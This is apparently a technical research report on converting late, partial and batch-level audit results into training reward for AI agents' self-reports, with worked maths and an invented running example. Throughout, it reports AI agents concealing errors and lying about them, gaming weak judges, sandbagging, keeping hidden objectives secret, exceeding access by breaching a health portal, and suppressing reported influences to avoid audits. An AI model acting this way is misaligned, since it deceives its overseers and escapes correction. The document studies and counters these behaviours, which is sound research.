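# Turning late, partial and batch-level audit results into training reward for an AI agent's self-reports

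## What self-reports and audits are, and why the reward is missing when training needs it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web or editing files, and using each result to choose the next step. An episode is one complete run on one task, from the instruction to the final output. At the end of an episode, the agent can write a self-report that states what it did and where it fell short. The people responsible for the agent rely on these reports because an episode may contain a hundred actions or more, and nobody has time to read every action. Finding out whether a self-report is true requires an audit, which is a costly check of what happened in the episode by people or trusted tools.

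Agents do not report reliably by default. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user asked. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on scores for its own outputs. They can reward the agent for reports that audits confirm. But training needs a score soon after each episode it uses, and audit results may arrive after the model has changed, cover only some of the episodes, or give one verdict on many episodes together. Converting such results into a reward for each episode requires statistical methods.

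### From a reward to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability of output $y$ on input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose each output earns a reward $R(x,y)$. The developer wants weights that make the average reward as large as possible:

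$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible outputs, and nobody can differentiate the reward, which may come from an engineer reading a log. An identity from calculus gets around both obstacles. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and with this substitution the slope of $J$ becomes an average over outputs that the model itself produces:

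$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. Here $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the vector of slopes with respect to all the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outputs sampled from the policy. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The factor in front of it, $R - b$, is the advantage, where $b$ is the baseline. Training makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

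The baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output it is compared with. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates. Suppose an agent writes false reports 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. With no baseline, each true report raises its own probability and a false report has no effect, so false reports become rarer only because true ones become more likely. With $b = 0.95$, the average reward, a true report has an advantage of 0.05 and a false one has an advantage of −0.95, which is 19 times as large in size.

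A common baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, uses this baseline. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used GRPO with groups of eight and computed each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean; standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. If 5% of reports are false, independently of each other, about two groups in three contain no false report ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), so rare dishonesty is hard to train away even with perfect and instant audits.

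One more step makes the formula fit self-reports. The output of an episode consists of the work $w$ and then the report $z$, and the logarithm of its probability splits into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(w, z \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, w)$$

A developer can therefore reward the work and the report separately, and apply the report's advantage only to the report's term. An agent that cheats and admits it then keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty.

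### How developers have trained self-reports so far

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) puts this split into practice. After the model's main answer, a system message asks for a confession, a second output that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and names the points on which the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the main answer's reward. From here on, "judge" means a scorer of this kind, an inexpensive automatic system, usually a language model, that rates every report but can be wrong. The paper's judge scores confessions immediately, without ground-truth labels for what the model actually did.

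OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that its researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour and that were unlike those in training. Averaged over the tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, that is a share of all runs, so it is hard to interpret without the rate of misconduct. The model would have left about 9% of its misconduct unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the runs, but 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

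OpenAI trained a model on tasks that set an exact word count for each sentence, and deliberately used a weaker model that could not count well to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit this in its answers, for instance by printing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. Surprisingly, its confessions became more accurate under the same judge, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

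Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing probabilities. On a hard programming task, an honest solution may have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession may also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, and if this evidence convinces the judge more than half the time, an honest confession has a higher expected reward than a lie.

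The argument is sound when an admission is easy to check. A denial that anything went wrong is harder to check, because the judge has to search the whole episode for a fault, which it was too weak to do in the first place. An agent that skipped a rare case, and can predict that the judge will not notice, is more likely to have a false denial accepted than one that miscounted words. Audits matter most for these denials.

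Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run, and greater thoroughness, rather than greater honesty, could account for most of the changes they found. Training changed little where the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the instruction it had broken, while the untrained one more often said it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately scoring low), mostly because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the motive. OpenAI chose its tests to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, which is different from pressuring the model to lie about it afterwards, and it reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Showing that training removes lying requires a model that lies in its reports beforehand, because there is no dishonesty to correct on questions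 the model would have answered honestly anyway.

Li and colleagues did start from a model that lied. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses no reward and instead trains GPT-4.1 to imitate written examples. They generated 385 school-level factual questions and made two short dialogues from each, one with a correct first answer and one with a false one, for a total of 770. In every dialogue, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns with a hidden objective, such as sending the user a suspicious link, and strict instructions to keep it secret. When asked directly afterwards, the untrained model denied the objective every time. The trained model's admissions identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect),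 and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the control runs. In response to follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

That is a large effect from very little data, but two features of the design limit what we can conclude from it about work reports. First, the training taught the model both to give false answers and to admit them, so the two lessons are mixed. Second, the test scored whether the model disclosed an instruction it had received, regardless of whether it had carried it out, while an audit of an agent's work checks what the agent did. Completion of the hidden objectives ranged from 45% to 100%.

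Later work differs mostly in which weights it trains to report honestly. OpenAI's method and that of Li and colleagues both train the same weights that do the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training could then, in principle, degrade the work. Its own variant keeps the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Asking for a report without training the model to give one may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a structured self-report requested only by a prompt, and found that it mirrored the accompanying prose.

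*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that self-reports are worth collecting. It adds an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The paper measures success by AUROC, the chance that a misbehaving case receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). Over held-out tests that included sycophancy, lying and cheating on code, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for a model with general honesty training and 0.776 for plain follow-up questions to the assistant. Two larger outside models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so a model seems able to report things about itself that an outsider with the same training cannot work out.

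Part of that training used reinforcement learning. The observer stated a probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way on an edited prompt. Its reward was a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and the true one, which the researchers estimated by sampling the assistant again. The labels described the original assistant, so if training had changed the assistant, the observer would have learned to describe a model that no longer existed. The same problem recurs with audits. The researchers used extra training steps to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, but a developer can't do that while training an agent to get better at its job.

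### Finding and verdict

In each of these experiments, the truth or a stand-in for it was easy to get. OpenAI had its judge, Li and colleagues knew which prompts contained a hidden objective because they had written them, and the observer's trainers could sample the assistant as often as they liked. When an agent is at work, someone has to check what it did, and the findings have two layers.

A finding is what an audit establishes about the agent's conduct, regardless of what the agent reported. A verdict is a judgment of whether a self-report agrees with the finding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small, typical case in which a coding agent reported that seven places in an interface had received a tooltip, including a chart button. For the button, the agent had added only the import, a line that makes the tooltip code available.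 The finding is that the button has no tooltip, and the verdict is that the report is false. If the agent had reported that the button was unfinished, the finding would be the same, but the verdict would be that the report is true.

| Finding | Agent reports no shortfall | Agent reports a shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shortfall | Report true | Report false (needless confession) |
| Shortfall | Report false (concealed or overlooked) | Report true, if it names the right shortfall |

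A reward for honesty has to depend on the verdict about the report. If it depends on the finding about the work, an agent that fell short loses reward however candidly it says so, and the reward becomes a second score for the work. *Unfaithful Work Reports* proposes a test that catches this mistake. The test keeps the record of the work fixed and scores an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. The task credit should be identical for all three, and only the reporting score should differ.

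A finding is about an episode, so it stays correct however much the model changes afterwards, whereas a verdict applies only to one report written by one version of the model.

Signals that are easier to obtain are poor replacements for either. In the cases that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined, software tests and health checks passed although the agent had not achieved the outcome it reported. Language-model judges can rely on confident wording. In one system the paper cites, a model learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from the judge without making it more accurate.

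### Late, partial and pooled results

The target reward is what a report would earn if its episode were audited immediately and on its own. Training should use this reward, but real audits come late, cover only some episodes, and give results for whole batches rather than single episodes.

A 2026 case shows how long a finding can take. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents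 tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. The portal held only aggregated data, according to a minister quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

The breach happened 54 days before the date by which OpenAI had recorded it. A model updated daily would have received 54 updates in that time. It is unclear whether this episode fed into training, because BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* places it in a training exercise and also calls it an evaluation. If it did, any reward from an automatic scorer would have gone into the weights long before anyone knew about the break-in. The accounts do not include what the agent reported, so they provide a finding about the breach but no verdict on whether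 the agent's report was accurate.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* describes another OpenAI disclosure, which is closer to self-reports. GPT-5.6 Sol writes summaries to continue a long task when its working memory is full. During reinforcement learning, it began to include instructions in them to hide errors from the user. These instructions appeared in 2.15% of its summaries. OpenAI's explanation is that misleading answers had earned higher rewards, so the reward given during training was wrong. The training run ended on 30 May 2026 and a monitor detected the behaviour on 9 July, forty days too late for any update in that run.

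Delays also vary widely. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent's contact with an outside chatbot about fifteen minutes after it happened. The article also describes a wider review that runs for several months, with OpenAI notifying affected organizations as it finds cases. An episode with no finding against it may therefore not have been reviewed yet.

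Audits are expensive, so the developer audits only a sample of episodes. The natural way to choose the sample is at random with a fixed audit rate, which is the probability, set and recorded in advance, that an episode receives an audit. Reports from unaudited episodes have no target reward, so whatever value the training code fills in becomes their reward in practice. It is tempting but dangerous to treat all of these reports as true.

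Bottman and Oblomkov studied an extreme version of that choice. Their models had to judge whether a program was buggy. The answer "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, while "correct" earned $b$ without any check. When $r$ times the model's success rate at finding such inputs was less than $b$, training tended to push the model towards calling buggy programs correct, unless its success rate rose fast enough during training. No run that started above that threshold collapsed into this behavior. Random audits are less extreme because any report might be checked. How much this possibility changes a report's expected reward depends on the audit rate and on the rule that sets the reward for an audited report.

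Results are pooled when a check can only be run on many episodes together. For example, twenty code changes by an agent may go out in one software release. The people who test it may learn only that something in the release does not match the agent's reports. Those twenty episodes form an audit batch, a group that receives one verdict. This is separate from the training batch, which is the set of episodes used in one update. Even a correct verdict may not show which report was false, but computing the policy gradient requires an advantage for each episode.

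### The running example

The numbers in this report come from a single invented case. A developer trains a coding agent that completes 10,000 episodes a day and ends each with a self-report. About 5% of these reports are false. The developer audits a random 5% of the episodes, and the results take 10 days or more to come back. Meanwhile, the developer updates the policy every day. Some of the work can be checked only in batches of 20.

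| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Episodes, each with one self-report | 10,000 a day |
| False reports | 500 a day (5%) |
| Audits | 500 a day (audit rate 5%) |
| False reports among the audited | about 25 a day |
| False reports that no audit covers | about 475 a day |
| Delay before a result | 10 days or more |
| Audits under way at any time | at least 5,000 |
| Updates to the policy during the delay | at least 10 |
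| False reports in an audit batch of 20 | 1 on average |

The two rates are both 5% only by coincidence. The first describes the agent, and the developer can only estimate it and hopes to change it, while the developer chooses the second.

Suppose the developer audits 5% of reports and gives every report a reward of 1 unless an audit has shown it to be false. A true report always gets 1, and a false one gets 0.95 on average. True reports are still favored, but only by 0.05, compared with 1 if every report were audited. A group baseline does not help much. With eight attempts at the same task, only about 6% of groups contain two or more audited reports to compare, and in most of those groups all the audited reports are true.

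If false reports occur independently in the pooled work, about 36% of audit batches contain none ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). The other 64% fail. A developer who gave every report in a failed batch a reward of 0 would punish about twelve honest reports for every false one.

Because audit results arrive late, none of the 10,000 new reports has a target reward when the developer computes today's update. The newest available results cover 500 reports written by a policy at least ten updates old, which may have written false reports more or less often than the current policy, or about different things. Importance ratios, which compare a report's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it, can correct for some of that change.

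## Define the reward for one audited report

A developer has to define the target reward first, because the methods for late, partial and pooled results are all used to estimate it. If the target reward favours silence, better estimates will only make the agent learn to stay silent sooner.

### Reports that answer yes or no

The simplest self-report answers one question: did the work fall short? Let $z = 1$ if the report admits a shortfall and $z = 0$ if it denies one. Let $s = 1$ if the audit finds a shortfall and $s = 0$ if it finds none. The report is false when $z$ and $s$ differ, and the target reward is

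$$R(z, s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z = s \\ -F & \text{if } z \neq s \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the penalty for a false report. Training responds only to differences between rewards, because the baseline absorbs any constant. With $F = 1$, this target is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, as in the running example.

A needless confession has to cost something too, or an agent could admit a shortfall every time and never lose. The two penalties need not be equal. Suppose that, given everything the agent can tell, the work fell short with probability $t$. If a false denial costs $F_d$ and a false admission costs $F_a$, denying loses $tF_d$ on average and admitting loses $(1-t)F_a$. Admitting is the better choice when

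$$t > \frac{F_a}{F_a + F_d}$$

If the penalties are equal, this threshold is one half, so an agent with a 40% chance of having broken something does best to deny it. A developer who wants the agent to report every shortfall that is more than 20% likely should make the penalty for a false denial four times the penalty for a needless confession.

One question per report is rarely enough, because an agent could admit a trivial fault and keep quiet about a serious one, and the formula would still count the report as true. If an agent reports that seven places in an interface now have tooltips, it has made seven claims, and each claim needs its own $z$ and $s$.

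### Reports that state a probability

A yes/no report also hides how sure the agent is. With a threshold of 20%, an agent at 21% and an agent at 99% give the same answer. The developer can instead ask for a probability $q$ that the work fell short and reward it with the Brier score:

$$R(q, s) = -(q - s)^2$$

An agent that states 0.9 loses 0.01 if there was a shortfall and 0.81 if there was none. To see which $q$ earns the most on average, weight the two outcomes by their probabilities and rearrange:

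$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -t(1-q)^2 - (1-t)q^2 = -(q-t)^2 - t(1-t)$$

The agent's statement does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero when $q = t$ and negative otherwise, so no other report scores as well as the truth. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

Squaring the distance between $q$ and $s$ is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, the average loss would be $t + q(1-2t)$, and an agent with $t = 0.3$ would do best by stating 0. Under the Brier score, that agent loses 0.21 on average if it states 0.3 and 0.30 if it states 0. If $q$ can only be 0 or 1, the Brier score becomes the yes/no reward with $F = 1$.

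Small distortions reduce the reward very little. Stating a probability of 0 when the true probability is 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.01 compared with an honest report, and by 0.0005 if only 5% of reports are audited. Multiplying the score by a constant makes the loss larger without changing the best report. The constant has to be large enough that the loss outweighs whatever the agent gains by sounding sure of its work.

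### When honesty pays

Suppose the agent knows that its work fell short. Let $c$ be the reward it gives up by admitting this, and let $p$ be the audit rate. Admitting costs $c$ every time. Denying costs $F$ if an audit follows, which is $pF$ on average. Honesty earns more when

$$pF > c$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, $F$ must exceed 20. If $F$ is only 1, as in the running example so far, honesty earns a higher expected reward only when an admission lowers the reward by less than 0.05.

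*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives a condition of this kind for a trading agent whose proposals need approval from a risk-manager agent. The trading agent gains $V$ if a misleading proposal gets through and loses $L$ if an audit exposes it. Ignoring the effort of writing, the agent does at least as well by being honest when $p(V + L) \ge V$. This is the same condition with $c = V$ and $F = V + L$, because an agent that is caught misses out on $V$ and also loses $L$.

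Their inequality also includes the effort of writing each report, but with the signs reversed. By their own payoffs, the penalty must be larger when an honest report takes more effort to write. They simulated the exchange with GPT-4.1 agents, and bad approvals stayed rare at every audit intensity, so the simulations don't show behaviour changing at the threshold.

### Separating the report's reward from the conduct

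The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to make $c$ small. An admission can lower the agent's reward when a single reward covers both the work and the report, because the scorer can mark the work down for a fault it would otherwise have missed. If the work's reward depends only on the work, it is the same for every report on that work and cancels when training compares two of them. Then $c$ is zero as far as this reward is concerned, and any positive $p$ and $F$ favour honesty.

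OpenAI used this separation in its work on confessions. The separation removes only the penalties that this one reward creates. A later training stage would bring back $c$ if it filtered out the episodes in which the agent honestly admits a fault.

The drawback is that the agent keeps the reward for its bad conduct. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the judge of the main answers got worse at detecting violations as training went on. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misconduct after the fact and do not prevent it.

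An agent that misbehaves more can also lie more, even if it lies about a smaller share of its misconduct. Suppose the agent in the running example has 1,000 shortfalls a day, admits half of them and conceals the other half, which accounts for all 500 false reports. If training on the work tripled the shortfalls to 3,000 and training on the reports cut the concealed share from 50% to 20%, the agent would file 600 false reports a day.

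A developer who also wants to punish the conduct itself, with a penalty $P$, can do so in two ways that have very different effects on honesty.

- If the penalty follows any proof of misconduct, including an admission, then admitting costs $P$ and denying costs $p(P + F)$ on average. With $P = 1$ and $p = 0.05$, $F$ must exceed 19.
- If the penalty follows only from random audits, it costs $pP$ on average whether or not the agent admits anything. The admission itself is free, so $c$ stays at zero.

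The random-audit version preserves honesty but weakens the penalty for misconduct. At a 5% audit rate, the agent's expected loss is only $0.05P$. The developer also has to leave the work's reward unchanged in unaudited episodes, even when the agent has confessed to cheating.

### How the choice of audits can undo a proper score

So far every report has had the same chance of an audit. A developer with few audits may prefer to use them on reports where the agent has admitted something, because there is a specific fault to look at. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this can give the agent more reward for staying silent than for admitting a fault, even when the score is strictly proper.

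The reports in their study concern the reasons for an answer. A model answers a question whose input divides into factors, such as the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in a maths problem. It then states, from 0 to 1, how much each factor influenced the answer. To audit a factor, the researchers change it three times and count how often the answer changes. For factor $j$, let $t_j$ be the true probability of a change, $q_j$ the stated influence and $p_j$ the probability of an audit. Three trials give only a rough estimate of $t_j$, with variance $v_j = t_j(1-t_j)/3$. The average Brier reward is

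$$-\sum_j p_j\big[(q_j - t_j)^2 + v_j\big]$$

If the audit probabilities are fixed, the model cannot affect the noise term $v_j$, and it earns the most by reporting truthfully. If $p_j$ instead rises in proportion to $q_j$, a factor reported as 0 is never audited, so the model loses nothing on it. When the model honestly reports a factor that sometimes changes the answer, it loses an average of $v_j$ per audit. The model can therefore get the highest available score, a total of 0, by reporting 0 for everything.

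One question in the study described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". Its answer changed when the researchers changed the identity factor, but it had reported that factor's influence as 0. Audits that sample factors in proportion to their reported influence would never have checked that factor.

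Adding a bonus $B$ for each audited factor that the model reported as influential discourages silence but rewards false admissions. A factor with no influence, reported at $q$, earns $B - q^2$ per audit, which is positive for any $q$ between 0 and $\sqrt{B}$.

Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 records from five language models on four benchmarks to calculate the best reports for a synthetic agent that exactly maximizes its expected reward.

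| Audit rule | Factors reported truthfully | Influence suppressed | Influence inflated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to reported influence | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1% is not very reassuring, because the agent probably hid every factor that mattered. The same percentage of factors is inflated under the bonus, and inflation is the predicted response for factors with no influence. So 63.1% of the factors probably had no influence, and 0 was the true report for them.

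The repair that worked was to spread a fixed share of the audits evenly, whatever the reports contain, and allocate the rest in proportion to reported influence. With this floor set at 10%, the agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully, and the total number of audits stayed the same. Two other strictly proper scores gave the same pattern, so the problem lies in how the developer chooses what to audit.

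A 10% floor is not always enough. The paper proves that honesty beats complete silence once the floor exceeds a threshold that depends on how noisy the audits are. For example, suppose only two of five factors have any influence. If changing either of those two alters the answer 90% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of about 8%. If it alters the answer half the time, the threshold is about 45%. The theorem doesn't cover partly distorted reports, which the paper checks only numerically.

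The developer can also cancel the noise's average effect on the reward. If $d$ is the share of the three trials in which the answer changed, then $d(1-d)/2$ equals $v_j$ on average. Adding it to each audited factor's score makes the average reward $-(q_j - t_j)^2$, so an honest report loses nothing on average, however often it is audited. Any floor above zero then makes the truthful report the single best one, although a very small floor leaves only a small penalty for lying. This follows from the algebra but still needs to be tested in training.

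Real language models followed the incentives less closely. When the five models chose from a list of possible reports with the expected reward printed next to each, they nearly always chose suppression under proportional audits and the truth under report-independent ones. But they could do this by picking the largest number, without understanding the audit rule. When the prompt described the rule without the rewards, the models adapted much less. In repeated rounds with feedback on their total reward, their choices shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models.

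In all of this, the models were only prompted, not trained on the rewards. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned more reward more likely, whether or not the model can infer the reason. The synthetic agent therefore shows better than the prompted models where long training could lead.

### Auditing denials instead of admissions

Audits may still depend on the report if they fall on the right reports. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study claims for benefits such as the US Supplemental Security Income program, which pays only people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each claim $k$ brings a payment. An audit happens with a probability $p_k$ that depends on the claim, and a false claim then costs a penalty:

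$$\text{average payoff of a false claim } k = \text{pay}(k) - p_k\,\text{pen}(k)$$

A claimant tells the truth if doing so brings a higher reward than the best false claim. When the only possible claims are "no shortfall", with the higher reward, and "shortfall", with the lower, this is the same honesty condition as before, with $c$ as the difference in reward and $F$ as the penalty. The paper constructs policies that audit only claims whose reward is high enough to make them worth making falsely. For self-reports, those are denials of a shortfall.

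The two papers reach opposite results about report-dependent audits because only one of them has honest parties expecting to lose something when audited. Das and colleagues penalize only false claims and assume that audits always get the facts right, so an honest claimant has no reason to avoid them. In the study of factor reports, every audit of an honest report about an uncertain influence carried an expected loss, which the reporter could avoid by staying silent.

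Das and colleagues also find that waiting to see the overall mix of claims before setting the audit rates has no advantage if no single claimant can shift the mix and some further assumptions hold. A developer can therefore commit in advance to one audit rate for denials and another for admissions. The rate for admissions can be zero only if admitting reduces the agent's reward. When $c$ is near zero, the agent loses almost nothing by confessing needlessly unless an audit might expose the confession as false.

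In the running example, suppose the developer uses 450 of the 500 daily audits on admissions and spreads the other 50 over all 10,000 episodes. A denial then has only a 0.5% chance of being audited, and $F$ must exceed $200c$ instead of $20c$. A 10% floor that repaired the synthetic agent's reports can be far too small when admitting lowers the agent's reward.

### When the audit itself is wrong

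Audits also make mistakes. Let $y = 1$ if the audit's verdict is that the report is false and $y = 0$ if it is that the report is true. The false-alarm rate $a$ is the probability of an adverse verdict on a true report, and the miss rate $b$ is the probability of a favourable verdict on a false one. Let $f$ be the correct answer, 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one. The average verdict is $a$ for a true report and $1 - b$ for a false one, or in one line

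$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid f] = a + (1 - a - b)f$$

Solving for $f$ gives the correction:

$$\hat f = \frac{y - a}{1 - a - b}$$

On average $\hat f$ equals $f$ if $a + b$ is below 1 and the developer knows both rates. The reward for an audited report becomes $-F\hat f$.

Take $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$. Of the 500 reports audited each day, 25 are false, and the audits catch 20 of them. The other 475 are true, but 2% of them, or 9.5 a day, get an adverse verdict. So about a third of the 29.5 adverse verdicts each day are wrong. Because most reports are true, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong verdicts.

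With these rates, $\hat f \approx 1.256$ for an adverse verdict and $\hat f \approx -0.026$ for a favourable one. It averages $0.02 \times 1.256 - 0.98 \times 0.026 \approx 0$ for a true report and $0.8 \times 1.256 - 0.2 \times 0.026 \approx 1$ for a false one. This does not make individual verdicts more reliable. An honest report that gets an adverse verdict still loses more than $F$, and the small credits to other honest reports offset that loss only on average.

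Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this correction from earlier work on mislabelled training data and extended it to more than two outcomes, which would suit verdicts such as "true", "incomplete" and "false". They show that the corrected reward has at least as much variance as the true one, with an upper bound that grows as $1/(1-a-b)^2$. At the rates above, the variance is about 1.9 times that of perfect verdicts, so measuring the share of false reports with the same precision takes nearly twice as many audits.

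#### When the correction changes anything

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all reports, and every report has the same chance of an audit, the correction changes the size of the average training update but not its direction. Uncorrected verdicts separate false reports from true ones by $1 - a - b = 0.78$ instead of 1, which makes the update weaker, and the baseline subtracts out the constant $a$. Standard GRPO removes even this difference in size when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out this cancellation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead.

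The correction was tested on maths problems with automatic checkers that made errors. In one test, the error rate depended on the answer's format. A small Qwen model's average score was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards and 31.2% after training with the correction. Part of that gain may come from dropping the group's standard deviation, since a correction that assumes constant error rates cannot remove errors that depend on format.

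The correction does matter for self-reports in three situations.

The first is when the agent loses $c$ by making an admission. Without the correction, audit errors shrink the average gap between an honest report and a lie, so honesty requires $p(1-a-b)F > c$. With $p = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, $F$ must exceed about 25.6 without the correction and 20 with it.

Unequal audit rates are more dangerous. Suppose the developer audits every admission but only 0.5% of denials. Without the correction, an honest admission loses $0.02F$ on average through false alarms, while a false denial loses only $0.005 \times 0.8 \times F = 0.004F$. Lying therefore earns more reward however large $F$ is, even with $c = 0$. With the correction, an honest admission loses nothing on average and a false denial loses $0.005F$.

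Errors also distort stated probabilities. Let $a$ and $b$ now describe errors in the finding of a shortfall. An agent that maximizes the uncorrected Brier score states the probability that the audit will find a shortfall, which is $a + (1-a-b)t$. It would state 0.8 when it is certain that its work fell short. Because $s$ is either 0 or 1, the score equals $-q^2 + 2qs - s$, and the developer can replace $s$ in this expression with the corrected value. Substituting the corrected value directly into the squared error would not give the right reward on average.

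#### Estimating the error rates

The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate than the miss rate. A more careful second audit of the roughly 30 adverse verdicts a day would show which ones were wrong. The 5 misses a day are spread among about 470 favourable verdicts, and rechecking a tenth of those verdicts would find one miss every two days.

Cai and colleagues offer a version that needs only $a$, the error rate that is easier to estimate. Applied to audits, the reward is $-F(y - a)$, without the division. A true report still earns 0 on average, while a false one loses $0.78F$ instead of $F$. In their tests, wrong estimates of the error rate hurt this version less than the full correction, which did worse when the estimated rates were too high. A developer who doesn't know $b$ can use this version and expect a somewhat smaller penalty than intended.

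The rates should be separate for admissions and denials, because denials are harder to check.

Even separate rates are averages, and some lies are harder to catch than others. Suppose audits miss 5% of crude false denials and 60% of subtle ones, for an overall miss rate of 20%. The corrected reward then penalizes a crude lie by about $1.19F$ on average and a subtle one by only $0.49F$. With $p = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, $F$ must exceed about 41 before honesty earns more expected reward than a subtle lie. A penalty between 20 and 41 would train the agent to stop telling crude lies, but subtle lies would still earn more than honesty, and the overall miss rate would rise as the mix changed. The developer therefore has to keep re-estimating the rates during training and set $F$ high enough to deter the lies that audits are most likely to miss.

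## Turn audits of a random sample into reward for every episode

A reward defined only for audited reports leaves 9,500 of the 10,000 daily reports in the running example without one. The developer can fill this gap in several ways, which train the agent to do different things.

Let $r$ be the target reward, 0 for a true report and −1 for a false one, which is the yes/no reward with $F = 1$. Let $A$ be 1 if the episode gets an audit and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the audit rate. A judge also scores every report on the same scale, and from here on $f$ is its score. Suppose that each day the judge accepts 150 of the 500 false reports and rejects 50 of the 9,500 true ones, so it is wrong on 200 reports, or 2%. Assume for now that audits are always right. If they aren't, the error-corrected verdict can replace $r$, which keeps the averages right but adds noise.

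### Four treatments of unaudited episodes

| Treatment | Reward | Average for a true report | Average for a false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | $r$, for audited episodes only | 0 | −1 |
| Give them zero | $Ar$ | 0 | −0.05 |
| Use the judge's score for every report | $f$ | −0.005 | −0.70 |
| Use the judge's score plus a weighted correction | $f + A(r-f)/p$ | 0 | −1 |

If every episode has the same audit rate, the audited reports are a fair sample of all reports, so leaving out the unaudited episodes estimates the right quantity. But the day's update uses 500 reports instead of 10,000.

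When some episodes are more likely to be audited than others, the average over audited episodes is biased. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose true average scores are 0.5 and 0.625. An auditor checks every case that the judge scores above one half and very few of the others. The audited averages are near 0.75 for the worse option and 0.25 for the better one, and more audits under the same rule don't remove the bias.

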